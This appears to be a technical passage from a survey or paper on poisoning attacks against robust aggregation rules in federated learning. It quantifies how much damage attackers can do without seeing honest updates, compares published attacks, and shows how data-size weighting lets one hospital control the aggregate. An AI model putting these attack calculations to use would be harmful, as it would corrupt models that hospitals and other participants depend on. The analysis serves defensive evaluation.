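Attackers can reach the plateau of the median's sensitivity curve without seeing the honest updates, by sending a huge number in every coordinate. A very distant vector works the same way against the geometric median. Seeing the honest updates would show attackers in which direction the plateau is highest, but this makes little difference if the updates are roughly symmetric. If the server also rejected implausibly large updates, attackers would have to estimate a plausible size.

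The trimmed mean is just as easy to attack, because very large values also do the most damage there, no matter how many values the server trims. Only the 2023 attack, which places the outliers just inside the trimming cutoff, requires the attacker to know the honest values.

The biweight and Talwar give no weight to distant values, so attackers have to estimate the centre and spread of the honest values in each coordinate. With ten samples from a normal distribution, their estimate of the centre is typically off by 0.32 standard deviations and their estimate of the standard deviation by about 24%. The biweight's ψ function has a broad peak, so an outlier placed 20% too close to the centre or too far from it still has 95% of the maximum pull. Averaged over many coordinates, attackers with ten samples can do about 90% of the damage they could do with exact knowledge.

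Talwar's pull drops to zero just beyond its peak, so an attacker who overshoots the peak loses all pull. An attacker who estimates the spread from ten samples does best to aim for about 2.0 spreads, short of the peak at 2.80, and achieves roughly 63% of the maximum pull. If the spread changes slowly, the attacker can improve the estimate by pooling samples from several rounds.

Against Krum, attackers have to estimate the honest average and the typical distance from it. The distance is easy in high dimension, because all pairs of honest updates lie almost equally far apart. With a million independent coordinates of standard deviation σ, this distance fluctuates by less than 0.1%. The average is harder to estimate. An average of m samples misses the honest average by about

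σ√(d/m).

Suppose a single attacker starts from this estimate and adds a deliberate deviation of length D. The estimation error is nearly perpendicular to the deviation, so the squared distance from the honest average is σ²d/m + D². Krum selects the update if that is less than σ²d, which gives

D < σ√d · √(1 − 1/m).

An attacker with two samples can cause 71% of the deviation possible with full knowledge, and one with ten samples can cause 95%. Baruch and colleagues also observed that attacking Krum takes only a few corrupted workers to make the estimates and one to send the malicious update. On the eleven-value sample, however, Krum's highest peak is only 0.05 wide, so an attacker would need to know the honest values almost exactly to hit it.

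The table summarizes these calculations for 10 attackers among 100 workers, assuming that coordinates are independent and Gaussian and that the attackers have 10 honest samples. The figures for Krum and MultiKrum are for many dimensions, and those for the biweight and Talwar are approximate.

| Rule | What the attackers must estimate | Share of full-knowledge displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Median, geometric median | nothing | 100% |
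| Trimmed mean, b = 10 | nothing | 100% |
| Krum, MultiKrum | average and typical distance | 96% |
| Biweight | centre and spread in each coordinate | 90% |
| Talwar | centre and spread in each coordinate | 63% |

### Finding the direction of the gradient

These percentages measure how far attackers can move the output in a direction of their choice. To oppose training, they also need the direction of the true gradient, which is much harder to estimate. If a coordinate of the gradient has mean μ, the attackers' average has the correct sign with probability

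Φ(|μ|√m / σ).

When μ = 0.1σ, an attacker with ten samples guesses the sign of μ correctly only 62% of the time. An attacker who also sees the 90 honest updates gets it right 84% of the time. When |μ| is much smaller than σ/√m, where m is the number of samples, the guess is little better than chance. The sign is easier to guess for coordinates with large gradients, and at μ = σ ten samples almost always give the correct sign.

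Suppose the true gradient in a million dimensions has length 100σ, or about 0.1σ per coordinate. Ten attackers can move the geometric median by 112σ whether or not they see the honest updates. If they aim against the average of their own ten updates, 34σ of that movement opposes the true gradient, compared with 79σ if they aim against the average of all 100 updates.

With ten samples, the attackers cannot reverse the average step in this model, however short the gradient is, because the noise in their estimate is 316σ long, much longer than the displacement they can cause. Twenty attackers could reverse it for gradients shorter than about 129σ, because they can cause a larger displacement and have a better estimate.

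Ten attackers can estimate the gradient more accurately by averaging their own updates over time. If the gradient changes little in ten rounds, they have 100 samples. Even when individual updates are hidden, the attackers can compare the model the server broadcasts after each round with the previous one to work out the last aggregate, which contains information from all the honest workers.

Attackers can also do without the gradient's direction, as Xie and colleagues did in their fixed-sign attack.

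### Measured comparisons

Baruch and colleagues designed ALIE for an attacker who knows only the corrupted workers' data. The attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation from these workers, assuming that all workers draw data from the same distribution. With 12 corrupted workers among 51, as in their main MNIST test, the estimated mean is typically off by 0.29 standard deviations. Baruch and colleagues limited the attack to 1.5 standard deviations to leave room for such errors. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under Krum fell by 33% when 5% of the workers, two or three of the 51, were corrupted. They did not test an attacker who sees the honest updates, so their results do not show how much the missing information weakened the attack.

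Choudhary and colleagues tested HIDRA, their attack on filtering rules, with and without access to the honest updates. All clients drew their data from the same distribution. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost with the standard filter.

| Task | Attackers see all updates | Attackers see only their own |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62 | 26 |

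HIDRA lost more than half its effect on CIFAR-10, so Choudhary and colleagues' description of the difference as relatively small fits only the first two tasks. HIDRA pushes against the honest average, so the attackers have to estimate the direction of that average. This is probably harder on CIFAR-10, where Baruch and colleagues expect workers' updates to differ more. The theory behind HIDRA covers only attackers with full knowledge, because the error in a partial sample depends too much on the setting.

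*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for centred clipping with 50 clients. Its own attack starts from one honest gradient and moves against that gradient's signs until the result reaches the clipping threshold. Attackers without access to the honest clients start instead from a gradient computed on their own clean data. The paper also tests the attack of Fang and colleagues. The table gives the model's accuracy with 20% malicious clients, so lower numbers mean more damage.

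| Task | No attack | Fang, updates seen | Fang, not seen | Yang, updates seen | Yang, not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 49% | 51% | 40% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66% | 21% | 25% | 11% | 10% |
| FEMNIST | 92% | 32% | 52% | 9% | 13% |

Clients had similar data in the first two tasks but different data in FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. On FEMNIST, the attack of Fang and colleagues became much weaker when it could not use the honest updates. The server also averaged clients' updates in random groups before clipping in this task, so the difference in data may not be the only cause. The attack of Yang and colleagues weakened only slightly because it needs just one plausible gradient as a starting point.

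Attackers who could not see the honest updates did not need to know the clipping threshold either. On Fashion-MNIST, they left the model with 47% accuracy when they stayed within the true threshold of 10, and with 9% when they assumed a threshold of 1,000. Clipping shortens a long vector but does not reject it, so attackers gain nothing by staying within the threshold, just as they gain nothing by staying within the trimmed mean's cut.

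### When workers have different data

The attackers' own updates are less informative when workers have different data. Suppose the workers' expected gradients vary with standard deviation s in each coordinate, in addition to random noise. An attacker who controls one worker can average away the noise by using more of that worker's data, but its estimate of the overall gradient will still be off by about s. With f workers, the error is about s/√f, however many batches each one computes.

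A lone attacker also sees no differences between workers, so it underestimates the spread of the honest updates. Against Krum or Talwar, this keeps its outlier well inside the accepted region, but the outlier does less damage than it could. Attackers on the plateau of the median's sensitivity curve don't have this problem. Differences between workers' data may even help them, because larger gaps between honest values let the median move farther.

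### When the attacker doesn't know the rule

A server can also keep its aggregation rule secret, but attackers can do harm without knowing the rule by sending a value just beyond the honest range. In the eleven-value sample, nine honest workers send the integers from −4 to 4. Two attackers who both send 5 shift all seven rules: the plain average and Talwar by 0.91, the biweight by 0.92, the median and the trimmed mean by 1, MultiKrum by 1.89 and Krum by 2. Talwar's shift is only 37% of its peak.

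In *MixTailor* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022), the server draws its rule for each round only after the updates arrive, so even attackers who know the full set of rules cannot predict the draw. Schroth and colleagues recommended this in 2023 as a possible defence against SCM, together with random changes to the rules' tuning constants. In 2024 they objected that one weak rule in the set spoils the average sensitivity curve.

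Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues prove a condition under which some weak members are harmless. Suppose an attack makes q of the M rules point the wrong way on average, while the others still make progress of at least β, measured by the inner product of their expected output with the gradient. Let λ be the greatest length of a failing rule's expected output and L the greatest length of the gradient. Each failing rule then does at most λL of harm, and the average output still points the right way if

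M/q > 1 + λL/β.

If λL is three times β, the set can tolerate failures in just under a quarter of its rules. If plain averaging is one of the rules, λ is unbounded and the condition fails, in line with the objection.

If all its members have bounded curves, MixTailor can have a smaller maximum displacement than any of them. On the eleven-value sample, identical outliers can move Krum by up to 3 and Talwar by up to 2.44. If the server chooses between the two with equal probability, the largest average displacement is 2.0, at about z = 5.55. The outliers that move Talwar the most, near 13.4, have little or no effect on Krum.

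The averaging argument also assumes that only the expected displacement matters. This is reasonable when small shifts build up over many rounds, but a single enormous shift can ruin a model even if the server rarely draws the rule that permits it. The curve also assumes identical outliers, so it underestimates attackers whose workers send different updates. For example, Baruch and colleagues suggest that one worker could send an extreme update in case the server uses plain averaging, while the others carry out ALIE.

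In the MixTailor experiments, 2 of 12 workers were malicious, and the server drew its aggregation rule from 64 variants of the median, Krum, the geometric median and Bulyan. The attackers sent the honest average multiplied by a negative number. A small multiple defeated Krum and a large one defeated the median, but under both attacks MixTailor stayed within 1% of the MNIST accuracy achieved by averaging only honest updates. However, at least one rule in the set did better than MixTailor under each attack.

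A more adaptive attacker picked one of the 64 rules at random in each round and tried four multiples to find the one that most harmed that rule. MixTailor's accuracy fell to about 92%, compared with 85–87% for the median, 83–85% for Krum and almost 98% for averaging only the honest updates.

This attacker guessed the rule instead of looking for an outlier that does the most damage on average across the set of 64 rules. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues argue that attacking many rules at once takes too much computation. But trying four multiples on every rule takes 256 aggregations, or about 1.3 seconds per round at the 5-millisecond average they report. The experiments therefore leave a stronger and computationally feasible attack untested.

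An attacker who runs such a search without seeing the honest updates needs substitutes for them. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues suggest replacing each unknown update with the average of the known ones. This fails if the attackers know only their own updates, because every simulated honest worker then sends the same vector, and a robust rule returns that vector whatever the attackers do. Drawing varied substitutes from a distribution fitted to the attackers' own updates would be better.

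### Attackers who can only change data

Some attackers can mislabel training examples but cannot send arbitrary updates, because the software on the worker still computes the gradient correctly. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues call data poisoning a relatively restrictive class of attack for this reason. The sensitivity curve may peak at a vector that these attackers cannot produce with any choice of data.

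A linear classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss shows how much the restriction matters. The gradient for one example is

(p − y)xᵀ,

where x is the input, p the vector of predicted probabilities, and y a vector with 1 for the given label and 0 for all others. Changing the label changes this gradient by exactly √2 · ‖x‖. If 10% of equally weighted workers mislabel all their examples and no input is longer than R, the average gradient moves by at most 0.14R.

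Plain averaging therefore has bounded error against such attackers. This is consistent with *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, which finds that averaging can do better than robust rules against them.

### A few hospitals

The number of workers an attacker can realistically control depends on the system. In a network of 10,000 phones, a contamination rate of 10% means 1,000 compromised devices. In a network of four hospitals, controlling just one gives a contamination rate of 25%.

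Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested aggregation rules on three medical datasets, with one or two attackers. Four hospitals held heart disease records, six regions held breast cancer records, and six centres held images of skin lesions. Krum and MultiKrum need at least five workers to tolerate one attacker, so the four hospitals could not use them. With four hospitals, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values averages the middle two, which gives the median.

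ALIE's formula also fails in such small groups. With one attacker among four or six workers, it gives a deviation of zero, so the attacker sends the honest average. Malkani therefore also tested a deviation of one standard deviation. Among the four heart hospitals, this lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points with median aggregation and by almost nothing with plain averaging. The attacker in this test could see the honest updates. A lone hospital without that access would have only its own update and could not calculate a standard deviation between hospitals.

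Servers often give larger hospitals more weight, which can let one hospital determine the aggregate by itself. In the skin-lesion data, one centre holds 53.4% of the training images. A weighted median returns the value at which the cumulative weight reaches one half, so it always returns this centre's value. The weighted geometric median does the same, because the centre's weight of 0.534 exceeds the others' combined weight of 0.466. If this centre is malicious, it can set the aggregate to any value without knowing the other updates.

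Malkani measured the damage by comparing each attack with a run in which the attacking hospital did not take part. This separates the effect of the attack from the loss of the hospital's honest data. The table shows the damage from the attack alone when the largest skin-lesion centre was malicious, averaged over all the attacks except ALIE. The damage is in points of balanced accuracy, which gives every type of lesion equal weight.

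| Rule | Equal weights | Weighted by data |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.8 | 25.1 |
| Geometric median | 3.3 | 19.5 |
| Centred clipping | 2.9 | 16.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| MultiKrum | gain of 2.0 | 1.7 |

The weighted trimmed mean and MultiKrum withstood the attack because they choose which values or updates to keep by count and apply the weights only afterwards. With equal weights, losing the centre's honest data often did more damage than the attack. The median lost 7.5 points from the missing data alone. Without the comparison run, this loss would have looked like a failure of the rule, although no rule could have prevented it.

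With the weighted median, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing, under every attack except ALIE. One of these attacks only changed the labels in the centre's training data. An attacker who can only poison data can therefore make the model almost useless if the server gives the attacker's worker more than half of the weight.

When two of the smaller centres attacked together, they did no measurable damage to the weighted median, compared with 6.6 points to the unweighted one. But the smaller centres also had no influence when they were honest. Without any attack, accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43% under the weighted median, compared with 74% under weighted averaging.

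Malkani assumes that hospitals report the size of their datasets truthfully. The smallest skin-lesion centre has 351 training images, and the other five have 18,246 between them. If the server did not check the reported sizes, the smallest centre could control the weighted median by claiming to have 18,247 images.
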